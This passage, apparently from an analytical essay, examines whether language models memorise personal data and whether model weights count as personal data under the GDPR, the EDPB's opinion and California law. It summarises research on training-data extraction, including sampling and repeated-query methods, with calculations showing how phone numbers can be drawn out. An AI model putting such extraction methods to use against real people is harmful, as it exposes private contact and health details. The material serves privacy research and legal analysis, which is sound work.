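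In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the proposal went well beyond writing the Court's ruling into law. They wrote that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission alone decide when coded data stop being personal, because that would change the scope of the whole law.

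The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition from an early draft. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Truth on the Market took the opposite side in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), complaining that regulators had already stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything". Tar's *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in August that governments were divided, with Germany and Sweden wanting the narrower definition and Portugal wanting no change.

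The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they would keep the present definition and add standards for coded data. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than a thousand amendments to the package, according to the campaign site that publishes GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The final text depends on negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The relative approach would survive if the present wording stayed, because the Court derived it from that wording. A laboratory that holds coded records and has no way to identify the patients could still treat the records as anonymous, but it would have to consider who might receive them next.

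## What counts as recall, and how it is shown

Under the European board's No Inference check, an answer about someone counts against a model only if it depends on that person's own data. A correct answer alone does not show this. Researchers test for it in several ways, but they use "memorisation" for quite different findings, and their published rates range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent.

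### Copied, completed, reworded or inferred

Suppose a choir's web page reads "Marta Vidal has led us since her kidney transplant. To join, call her on", followed by her phone number. A model trained on this page might reveal something about her in several ways.

In verbatim extraction, someone who has never seen the page gets the model to output its exact words. The number of training documents containing those words matters, because few people would object to a model reproducing a software licence that appears on thousands of sites. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call a string *k*-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most *k* training documents. If Marta's number appears only on the choir's page, *k* is 1.

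A tester who has the page can instead give the model the page's opening words and check whether it produces the rest. Xiong and colleagues call text that passes this test discoverably memorised. The test is quick and easy to score, so many published rates come from it. But someone who can supply the opening words usually has the phone number too, so the result is better evidence of what the model has retained than of what a stranger could learn from it.

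A model can also give a fact in new words, for example by answering that Marta has a donated kidney. Tests that require the exact words miss this, so some researchers accept near-copies, such as a continuation that differs from the original in no more than a tenth of its tokens. This method suits prose better than personal details. A phone number with one wrong digit out of nine is useless or belongs to someone else. The method would also miss "she has a donated kidney", which reveals the same fact as the page but shares hardly any words with it.

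Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that a particular document makes. Researchers train some models with the document and others without it, then compare their predictions. For Marta's number, the measure could be

Pr(number, if the page was in the training data) − Pr(number, if it was not).

This comes closest to measuring recall, but it can miss it when a detail appears in several places. If ten other sites list Marta's number, leaving out the choir's page changes almost nothing, so the score is near zero even though the model has retained the number.

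Finally, a model may infer something that appears in no document. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. If a model concludes from Marta's posts that she is in her sixties, that is not recall, though she may well object. The account matching that Lermen and colleagues tested is not recall either, because it works from clues in the posts themselves.

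### What came out of GPT-2

In 2020, the usual view was that large language models memorised very little, because they trained on huge datasets and did almost as well on new text as on their training text. Carlini and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They chose GPT-2 partly because those pages were public, so any personal details they found would already be public.

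The researchers generated 600,000 passages with the largest version of GPT-2. For a third, they gave it no text to start from. For another third, they made the early word choices more random, and for the rest they supplied a few words of web text. They then looked for passages to which GPT-2 gave a suspiciously high probability, mostly by comparing that probability with results from a smaller model or a file-compression program. The three ways of generating text and six ways of ranking it gave 18 lists, and they took 100 passages from each.

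For each of these 1,800 candidates, one of the researchers searched the web for an exact match. GPT-2's developers then checked the candidates against the training data and confirmed that 604 appeared there. Of these, 46 named individuals who were not in the news and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One passage gave a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number, which had been online as the contact details for a software project.

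The researchers picked out the passages that looked most like copies and confirmed about a third of them, so that fraction overstates how often GPT-2 leaks training text. They did not try to find a particular person's details, but they showed that a model could output a private individual's phone number when nobody had asked for it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later showed that production chat models leak training text too.

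### One right answer in a thousand

Most completion tests take one answer from the model, using the most probable token at each step. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much memorized text a single try can miss.

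In one example, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters correctly continued a training passage for 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was the second most probable, so under the standard test, which always takes the most probable token, the output diverged from the passage there and never returned to it. When the researchers had the model choose at random among the 40 most probable tokens, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly. Thirteen attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of producing the passage at least once.

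If a detail has probability *p* of appearing in one answer, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* independent answers is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a detail appears in one answer in a thousand on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in a thousand queries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With about 3,000 queries, the chance rises to 95 per cent. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that do not have to generate text from left to right.

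The thousand queries could come from one person or from a thousand people who each ask once. The one person would get a thousand answers, nearly all wrong, and have to find the right one, much like the attacker in Benitez and Malin's calculation. Hayes and colleagues reply that attackers can often check the answers. An attacker can easily check a phone number by calling it, but usually can't check a diagnosis so easily.

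With enough queries, chance alone will produce any short string. A given nine-digit number has a 63 per cent chance of turning up in a billion random guesses, whether or not it was in the training data. To show recall, researchers have to compare how often the model produces a detail with how often they would expect it to if the detail had not been in the training data.

### Biographies planted in the training data

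Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, made that comparison possible by adding invented personal details to the training text of their models, which had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They created biographies of fictional people, with nine facts each, including a birthday, a university and an email address, and randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The biographies that never appeared show how often a model guesses a fact correctly without having seen it.

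In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies of a biography were enough for nearly 100 per cent accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the other facts in it. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name. Some tests offered a list of possible answers, and choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer unaided. The models retained some kinds of fact better than others, so a model might give a person's occupation correctly but get the email address wrong.

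Auxiliary data helped in these tests because they repeated more of the training text. In linkage, auxiliary data help by supplying the missing name, but here the prompt already included it.

When Wei and colleagues planted differently worded versions of each biography, the models could still supply the facts. Given only the name, the larger model did better when trained on many versions than when trained on exact copies. This is good evidence of recall in the fuller sense, where a model can give the fact in answer to a new question. Rewording also limits a common precaution, which is to remove duplicates from the training data. According to research that Xiong and colleagues review, removing them cuts the output of memorised text about tenfold, but a program that removes identical passages will leave in ten news stories that describe the same illness in different words.

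Sixteen copies had less effect when Wei and colleagues used 500 billion tokens of training text, so sixteen is not a general threshold. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, and when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than usual. Commercial models train on far more text, which should weaken memorisation, but many are also much larger, which strengthens it.

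The researchers also planted chat logs written to fit invented personalities, to see whether the models could infer traits that the chats did not state outright. Given a username, the models did little better than chance at picking the right personality from ten. When they had to match a personality to a username, the best result was 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. That is weak inference, but these models are small, and the models in Staab's study were given the posts as input.

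Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, measured counterfactual memorisation for individual sentences. They used 10,000 medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian, and trained ten classifiers per language to compare those that had seen a given sentence with those that had not. For most sentences, having seen the sentence made almost no difference. In English and Italian, 5 to 8 per cent of sentences had a measurable effect, and French had a few much stronger cases. The classifiers only sorted texts by length and did not generate any, so these scores don't measure how often a chatbot would repeat a diagnosis. But they suggest that a low average can hide a few strongly memorised texts, just as Ohio's low average risk hid a few dozen people who were easy to identify.

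### Ranking true facts against false ones

Outsiders cannot plant biographies in someone else's trained model, so they have to test it on real people. Staufer built a dataset called WikiMem to do this, using Wikidata, a public database of facts. The tests covered five facts about each of 200 people: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Half of the people were well known, and half had little written about them online. The program compared each true value with 100 false ones in 11 differently worded sentences, and the model passed the test for a sentence if the true value got the highest score.

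Probability alone would be a poor score, because "actor" is more likely than "zookeeper" after almost any name. Staufer's formula adjusts for this by comparing the person's name with the phrase "this person" and with similar-looking names. At the setting Staufer used, the terms for "this person" cancel out, which leaves

score = average NLL with the similar names − NLL with the real name.

The less probable a sentence is under the model, the larger its negative log-likelihood (NLL). A value scores highly if using the real name in the sentence makes that value much more probable.

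On the stricter of two counts, Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, passed 38.8 per cent of the time for well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the others. On the looser count, which required only one of the 11 wordings to succeed, the rate for well-known people rose above 80 per cent. Staufer describes the strict count inconsistently, sometimes as the share of wordings that succeed and sometimes as a requirement that all 11 do. The study covered 15 models and gives detailed rates for nine. Larger models generally scored better than the smallest, but a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion.

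A high rank does not establish recall. The similar-looking names are scrambled versions, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". A scrambled name gives fewer clues to a person's sex, language or nationality than a real one, so some of the facts that ranked first may be guesses from the real name. A model that ranks a true statement above 100 false ones also might never write it in a conversation.

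Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates, the opposite of what happened with the planted biographies. Staufer suggests that the extra facts make more continuations plausible. Another likely reason is that Wei and colleagues' prompts repeated the training text word for word, while Staufer's combined facts in sentences that may not have been in the models' training data.

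Even the lesser-known people in WikiMem have Wikidata entries. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapted the method to commercial models and tested it on 303 ordinary EU residents. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was right at least 60 per cent of the time for 11 of 50 traits, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken.

Staufer and Morehouse point out that the model did well even on less common traits, such as blue eyes, although brown is the most common eye colour worldwide. This is weak evidence of recall, because blue eyes are common in much of northern Europe and would be a good guess for someone with a Finnish name. The researchers also warn that plausible inference can look like knowledge in tests of this kind. A correct answer about a trait that is hard to guess from a name, such as blood type, would be better evidence.

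### Why an email address proves less than a phone number

Suppose a prompt says that Lena Hart works at the Orchard Museum and asks for her work email address. Many employers use the first name, a dot and the last name in email addresses, and the museum's web domain is easy to guess. Say a model gets the address right 60 per cent of the time when the address was not in its training data, and 66 per cent when it was. A correct answer is then only 1.1 times as likely when the address was in the training data as when it was not.

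Now suppose the prompt asks for Hart's mobile number, whose first two digits are predictable and other seven random. A model not trained on the number would get it right about once in ten million tries. If a model trained on it got it right three times in ten, a correct answer would be three million times as likely from that model. One correct phone number is therefore strong evidence of recall, unlike one correct email address, which is hardly any evidence.

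Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, applied this reasoning to 32 languages. They used the mGPT models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters, because the training text is public. From that text they collected names that appeared together with an email address and a phone number. To measure how much of each detail the prompt gave away, they divided the length of the longest string shared by the prompt and the detail by the length of the detail. If the prompt contained Hart's name, the part of her email address before the @ would score close to 1 and her phone number close to 0.

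Given the 100 tokens that came before each detail in the training text, the largest model completed 527 of the email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 of the phone numbers (0.23 per cent). In most of these cases, the prompt already contained text similar to the answer. The overlap between prompt and answer averaged 0.90 for the email addresses it completed and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18, and many of the successful prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by only a digit or two. When the overlap was low, success rates were almost zero in every language.

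Prompts that gave the person's name without the original text worked even less well. The largest model got 0.06 per cent of the email addresses right. About 80 per cent of the correct addresses across the models were on common public domains, mainly Gmail, and closely followed the person's name. The models could also produce addresses that had not been in the training data. The few phone numbers they got right were all Russian, and in each case the person's email address already contained the digits.

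Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies exaggerated how much personal data models memorise, and they have a strong case for email addresses. The 13.6 per cent that Subramani and colleagues reported for Pythia came from the same kind of completion test, so some of those successes may also have been guesses. But a model can recall a detail that it could also have guessed, so leaving out the easy prompts removes unreliable evidence without showing that the model retained nothing. The planted biographies also show how much repetition matters, so an average over all the training text is little comfort to someone whose number is on dozens of pages.

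The researchers also used prompts that asked for personal email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. They judged the leakage negligible, with success rates of about 0.3 per cent for the largest model, but these successes included 2,074 real phone numbers. Some could be coincidences, because so many numbers are in use that random digits will sometimes match one.

Luo and colleagues tried eight methods of telling whether a passage containing an email address had been in the training data. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an outsider could not reliably tell even whether a model had trained on someone's page.

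Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose number Gemini gave to strangers, faces the same difficulty. A phone number is hard to guess, which is evidence of recall, though weaker evidence if Hernández-Orallo is right about how models produce digits. Google could help settle the question by searching its training data. If the number isn't there in any form, the model cannot have recalled it. If it appears next to the name of a pharmacy, recall is the most likely explanation.

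### Limiting what one document can add

A developer can also limit memorisation in advance by training with differential privacy. Let *D* be the training data, *D′* the same data without one document, and *M* the training procedure, which includes some randomness. Then for any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. No outcome can become more than *e*^ε times as likely because of that document, apart from a tiny allowance δ. To achieve this, the training program caps how far any one piece of text can shift the weights in a single step, and then adds random noise.

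Google trained a model with 1 billion parameters, VaultGemma, in this way from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose Marta's phone number appears only once in the training data, and that without it a model would produce those nine digits once in a billion tries. Since *e*² is about 7.4, adding her number can raise the chance to no more than

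7.4 × 10⁻⁹ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹,

or about one in 130 million. Repeated queries do not wear the guarantee down, because the noise has already gone into the weights. After a thousand queries, the chance of having seen the number at least once is still below one in 100,000, compared with 63 per cent in the earlier example.

Differential privacy's guarantee is much weaker for details that are easy to guess, such as a predictable email address, than for a random number. If a model would produce Lena Hart's email address 10 per cent of the time without having trained on it, the formula allows up to 74 per cent after training on it, though the actual rate could be lower.

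In Google's own test, VaultGemma did not complete any of roughly a million training samples, even approximately. All the other Gemma models showed some memorisation, though the newer ones showed less. The protection made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2 per cent on a test of trivia questions, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8 per cent.

VaultGemma's ε of 2 is nominally stricter than Apple's 16 per day, but it covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a few pages of text) rather than a person. In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

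The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of copies grows. With *k* copies, the factor *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε), and the allowance δ grows too. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. With seven copies of Marta's number, the ceiling on the model's chance of producing it in one try rises from one in 130 million to about one in 800. With ten copies, it rises to 49 per cent.

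In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma2-2B, which was trained in a similar way but without the privacy protection. With five tries per passage, the rates rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent.

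This does not contradict Google's result or break the guarantee, because Google sampled its training data evenly and Diwan and colleagues deliberately chose repeated text. But "no detectable memorisation" was true only of the kind of text Google had tested. The gap between the two models may overstate the benefit of differential privacy, since Gemma2-2B is about twice as large as VaultGemma and larger models memorise more. However, Llama-3.2-1B, closer to VaultGemma in size, did almost as badly as Gemma2-2B, at 10.7 per cent.

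Diwan and colleagues also found information about real people in two of 200 other outputs. They accept that this is not evidence of memorisation, because they could not search VaultGemma's training data. Such matches can also arise by chance, since a common name paired with a large employer will often fit a real person.

Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee for each user would be better wherever developers can tell which data belong to whom. Developers can do this for messages stored under an account. For text from the open web, they would first have to find every page that mentions Marta, including those that misspell her name, and distinguish her from all other people named Marta Vidal.

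## Are the model's weights themselves personal data?

Suppose a company trains a model on the choir's web page and puts the weights online. A month later, a stranger asks the model how to reach Marta Vidal and gets her phone number. That answer is personal data because it tells the stranger something about a named person, and hardly anyone disputes this. People disagree about whether the weights were already personal data during the month before, when people could download them but nobody had asked the model about her. Netflix's ratings were in a similar position between their release and the first match.

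### What depends on the answer

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. If the weights contain Vidal's number, she can ask the developer to remove it from them, but if only the chatbot's answers contain it, the developer can satisfy her by filtering the answers.

Filtering the number out of the model's answers is much easier than removing it from the model. Nobody can find the number among billions of weights, so the sure way to remove it is to delete the page from the training data and retrain the model, which is very expensive. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, report the results of a consultation by Germany's federal data protection authority, where they work. Of the answers about people's rights, 76 per cent favoured measures outside the model, such as filters. Only 4 per cent considered "unlearning",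 removing data from a model without full retraining, usable. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI*, a response to the consultation, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) warns that unlearning one person's data can make other people's easier to extract, so a filter may sometimes be the better remedy.

But anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter. If the weights are personal data, a company that only keeps a copy on its server is also processing personal data, because the GDPR counts storage as processing. The company would need a legal basis for keeping the file, and Vidal could send it a request. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) tell researchers in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* that these duties matter even when they share a model on a public site.

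The answer also affects who is liable before anyone has queried the model. All sides agree that training on personal data is processing, so a developer with no right to use the choir's page broke the law during training, whatever ended up in the weights. If the weights contain her number, the developer also needs a justification for as long as it keeps them. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe an opposing view, that a memorised medical record is like a record in a database nobody has yet broken into. On this view, the holder must guard against extraction but has not yet harmed the patient. They take a middle position themselves, arguing that memorisation needs a legal justification from the start and that the harm grows as the information becomes accessible outside its original setting.

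### The case that a model stores nothing about anyone

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI), sets out the clearest argument against treating weights as personal data. Before training, a program cuts text into tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens go together. The model learns, for example, that "Mü" is followed more often by "ller" than by "he", which would complete the word *Mühe* (German for "effort"). According to the authority, this is a fact about the German language and not about anyone called Mia Müller.

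The Hamburg authority contrasts these fragments with things the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The authority also cites the Danish regulator, which in 2023 compared a model to a statistical report. The German industry association Bitkom reasons similarly in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025). It defines storage as keeping data so that someone can retrieve them in their original format, and says a model learns statistical relationships instead.

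The Hamburg paper therefore concludes that keeping a model on a server is not processing personal data, that people's rights of access and erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to its weights, and that a company may use a model even if its developer trained it unlawfully.

The argument from tokens would also imply that a spreadsheet containing Vidal's number isn't personal data, since it stores the number as separate digits and no single digit is about her. The spreadsheet is personal data because it keeps the digits in order and links them to her name. A model can do the same with probabilities. If it gives each correct digit a 90 per cent chance after the words "Marta Vidal, call her on", those probabilities are a fact about her phone number, not about Spanish or English. The authority's example, Mia Müller, favours its argument because Müller is one of the most common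 surnames in Germany, so a model can complete the name without having read about her.

Bitkom's definition has a similar problem, because someone who gets all nine digits back has retrieved them in their original format. The comparison with a statistical report doesn't settle much either. The total pay of six engineers is a statistic, and it revealed the sixth engineer's salary to anyone who knew what the other five earned.

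The authority is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model, since the model is so much smaller. Bortnikov and Gosten give the training data of Meta's Llama 3-70B as 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes each. The model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, about 1/430 of that. But a nine-digit number needs only about 30 bits, so even one per cent of the weights would have room for more than 300 million such numbers. The model almost certainly holds far fewer, but its size is no reason to think Vidal's number is missing.

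The Hamburg paper also argues that extraction takes too much effort to count as a means reasonably likely to be used. Researchers had reported spending only $200 on queries to extract training data from a model. The Hamburg authority replies that this figure leaves out their time and expertise, and the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text to see which passages were real. It adds that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany, and an illegal means generally doesn't count under the *Breyer* ruling.

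Researchers need all that text to prove that a model has memorised something, but a stranger who wants to reach Vidal can ring the number and see who answers. According to Pesch, chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…". Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own computer may have no safeguards to bypass.

The Hamburg authority seems to have retreated from its view that models contain no personal data. In its annual report for 2024, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), it wrote that an opinion from the European Data Protection Board had ended the debate for now. In May 2025 it gave evidence at a hearing in Cologne, where a consumer group was trying to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Pesch reports, citing two sources, that the authority expressly gave up its earlier view at the hearing. *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz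 2025* doesn't mention this, but in it the authority complains that the data of millions of users has irrevocably gone into Meta's model, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier view.

### Running a model backwards

Long before the Hamburg paper, Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argued in *Algorithms that Remember* that some models might be personal data. They focused on models that classify or predict, such as those that recognise faces or recommend drug doses. Their argument relied on membership inference, which tests whether someone's record was in the training data, and model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to work out its inputs.

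In one inversion attack they discuss, researchers used a face-recognition model and a person's name to search for the image that the model most confidently matched to that name. The results were blurry, but people could use them to pick the right person out of a line-up with up to 95 per cent accuracy. In another attack, someone who knew a patient's age, background and dose of the blood thinner warfarin could use a dosing model to guess the patient's genetic markers.

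Veale, Binns and Edwards compare such a model to coded data, which are personal data for anyone who has the list of codes. A model may likewise be personal data for someone who already knows enough about people in its training set to extract more facts about them from it. On this argument, the weights can be personal data without containing a readable record of anyone.

The face attack supports this better than the warfarin one. A model can't produce a recognisable likeness of someone from a name unless it has learned that person's face. But an attacker could make the warfarin guess about a patient who was never in the study, because the guess relies largely on the general relationship between genes and doses. The argument therefore needs something like the European board's later No Inference check, to exclude guesses that don't depend on the patient's own record.

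Language models make the attack simpler, because the attacker may need only a name and the answer arrives in words.

### The European board's test

In September 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December, concludes that such a model is not always anonymous. Information from the training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights as mathematical objects, and people may still be able to extract it. A model designed to provide personal data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

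For other models, a regulator has to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data went into the training: that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that somebody could get it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The regulator has to judge both by considering all the means reasonably likely to be used.

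This must hold for every person, which is a demanding requirement. VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee is strong for a phone number on a single page but weak for one that appears ten times in the training text. The actual risk to people whose details are repeated may be small, but Google would need evidence beyond the guarantee to show that.

To judge the likelihood, regulators should consider the training data (such as how unusual and precise the records are), the model and how the developer trained it. The other factors, such as access, outside information and cost, are much the same as in the board's later guidelines on anonymisation. Regulators should also consider people who were never meant to have the model, such as someone who has stolen it.

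This is why a public model and an internal one can be judged differently. Anyone can attack a public model by any method, while an internal one may be open only to a few hundred employees. Regulators may therefore accept less testing for the internal model. But employees can come across other people's data without attacking the model. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, imagine a hospital whose note-writing software was trained on old discharge summaries. A doctor begins a line about a follow-up appointment and accepts the suggested ending, which puts another patient's name and phone number into the chart.

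An output filter helps the developer's case when a regulator assesses whether personal data can be extracted through queries, but not when the regulator assesses direct access to the weights. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to rely on steps it took before or during training. The board lists the choice of sources, the removal of unnecessary personal data, and training methods that limit memorisation, especially differential privacy, though none of these is conclusive by itself.

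The developer has to prove its claim with documents. These should cover the risks it considered, the measures it took for each source of data, and who tested the model, how and with what results. They may also include the ratio of training data to parameters, which for Llama 3-70B is about 214 tokens per weight. The tests should include attempts to make the model repeat its training text and to find out whether that text included particular people's data. Resisting known attacks doesn't prove that the model would resist others. If the regulator finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance, even without evidence that anyone's data leaked.

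That puts the burden of proof on developers, roughly as Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted, though developers have to show only that the risk is insignificant, not that linkage is impossible. The HmbBfDI, which took part in the preparatory work, calls the standard demanding and says that models have generally not met it in practice. It also thinks that the board had specialised systems in mind, and that the opinion sometimes creates more uncertainty than it resolves for today's large language models.

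Of the 30 submissions to the German consultation, one-sixth said that language models are never anonymous, one-sixth that they always are, and two-thirds that it depends on the risk. One reply, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, saw "no realistic circumstances" in which they would be anonymous. The federal authority considers full anonymisation of AI models "generally not reliably possible", according to IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models*. That view seems right under the board's test for large models trained on the open web and released for anyone to download. Carlini and Subramani and their colleagues extracted real contact details from small public models, and a developer would have to show that nobody could do so for any person in the model's training data.

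If a developer trained such a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data. As a last resort, they can order it to erase the model itself, after considering whether retraining would be enough. A company that uses someone else's model should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. This duty contradicts the Hamburg paper, under which the developer's breach never affects a company that uses the model. But the board agrees that the earlier breach shouldn't make later use unlawful if the developer really has made the model anonymous.

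### Personal data for whom?

The *SRB* judgment came in September 2025, nine months after the opinion. If the same coded comments can be personal data for the SRB but anonymous for Deloitte, a model's weights might also be personal data for one company but anonymous for another.

The developer has the weakest claim that its weights are anonymous, because it holds the training text and can check which outputs are real. A company that downloads the model doesn't have that text and might compare itself to Deloitte, but the comparison works only if the company lacks something it needs to identify people. Deloitte could not type a shareholder's name and get back that shareholder's comments, whereas anyone with the weights can type "Marta Vidal" and get back whatever the model recalls about her.

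The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already argued before the judgment that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, in coded form, and that the prompt is the key. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use the key depends on the application. A company that uses a model only to sort invoices on a locked server, where nobody can enter prompts, has a fair case that the weights are anonymous in its hands, but a company that runs the same weights as a public chatbot does not. Pesch considers general-purpose models personal data but reaches a similar practical result, because an ordinary company that uses one for a specific task usually adds little to the risk of identification. She thinks regulators should concentrate on what the company does with the model and on any data it adds.

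A developer that publishes weights can't rely on the invoice firm's position. It gives the file to everyone, including people who will ask about Vidal, and the board reads the case law as requiring the developer to take such recipients into account. The judgment also doesn't support the Hamburg argument that weights don't relate to anybody, whatever means of identification the holder has.

### California's answer

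California amended its consumer privacy law while Europe was still debating the question. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember who wrote the bill, said in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) that it was "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models don't store private data.

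Under the bill, personal information need not be a readable record, and the comparison with compressed files is apt. But "capable" is a loose word. A model that has never seen Vidal's number could produce it by chance once in a billion tries, and it would be odd to say that her number exists in that model. The European test at least takes into account how likely the output is. California's wording makes sense only if "capable" means able to output the information by recall, because the system learned it.

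The wording also refers to AI systems, not models. A chatbot that blocks every phone number may be incapable of giving out Vidal's, even though its weights could produce the number without the block. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs them without the block has a system that can give out the number. A court would have to decide whether the number existed in the weights all along. The law also excludes much information that is lawfully available to the public, so it may not cover the choir's web page.

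American health law has no rule specifically for model weights. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest that evidence that a model reproduces patients' information could cast doubt on whether a hospital still meets Safe Harbor's "actual knowledge" condition, though they consider the law unsettled.

### Song lyrics and photographs

Courts in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains its training data, because copyright restricts copying. Two ruled within a week of each other in November 2025.

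In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which OpenAI's models had produced largely intact in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models didn't store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. The Munich Regional Court disagreed. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the matching passages were too long to be coincidence. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics, even though the words were there only as probabilities spread over the parameters, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It also found that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copying works to analyse them, not keeping them in a model. The judgment was open to appeal.

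A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an intangible object such as a file of weights could be an infringing copy, but only if it contained a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's works. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

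The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges specific lyrics that the models had produced. In London, Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying, but did not claim that the weights contained its photographs, so the ruling is weak evidence that models never contain training data. In 2023, Carlini and other researchers extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, though only by concentrating on images that occurred many times in its training data.

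Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) make the general case for the Munich view in *The Files Are in the Computer*. They say that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that work. The copy is then in the model, whether or not anyone has asked for it. A user's prompt doesn't create the lyrics, because the same prompt doesn't produce them in a model that never learned them. They don't conclude that every model is a copy of everything in its training data, or that every copy is unlawful.

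The same reasoning works against the Hamburg paper. If probabilities can hold a song lyric, they can hold a phone number, even though the model builds each answer afresh from tokens. A court or regulator would still need evidence that the model holds the particular detail in question. The nine songs were famous, and their words presumably appeared on many websites, so the ruling is weak evidence that a model would hold a phone number that appeared on only one.

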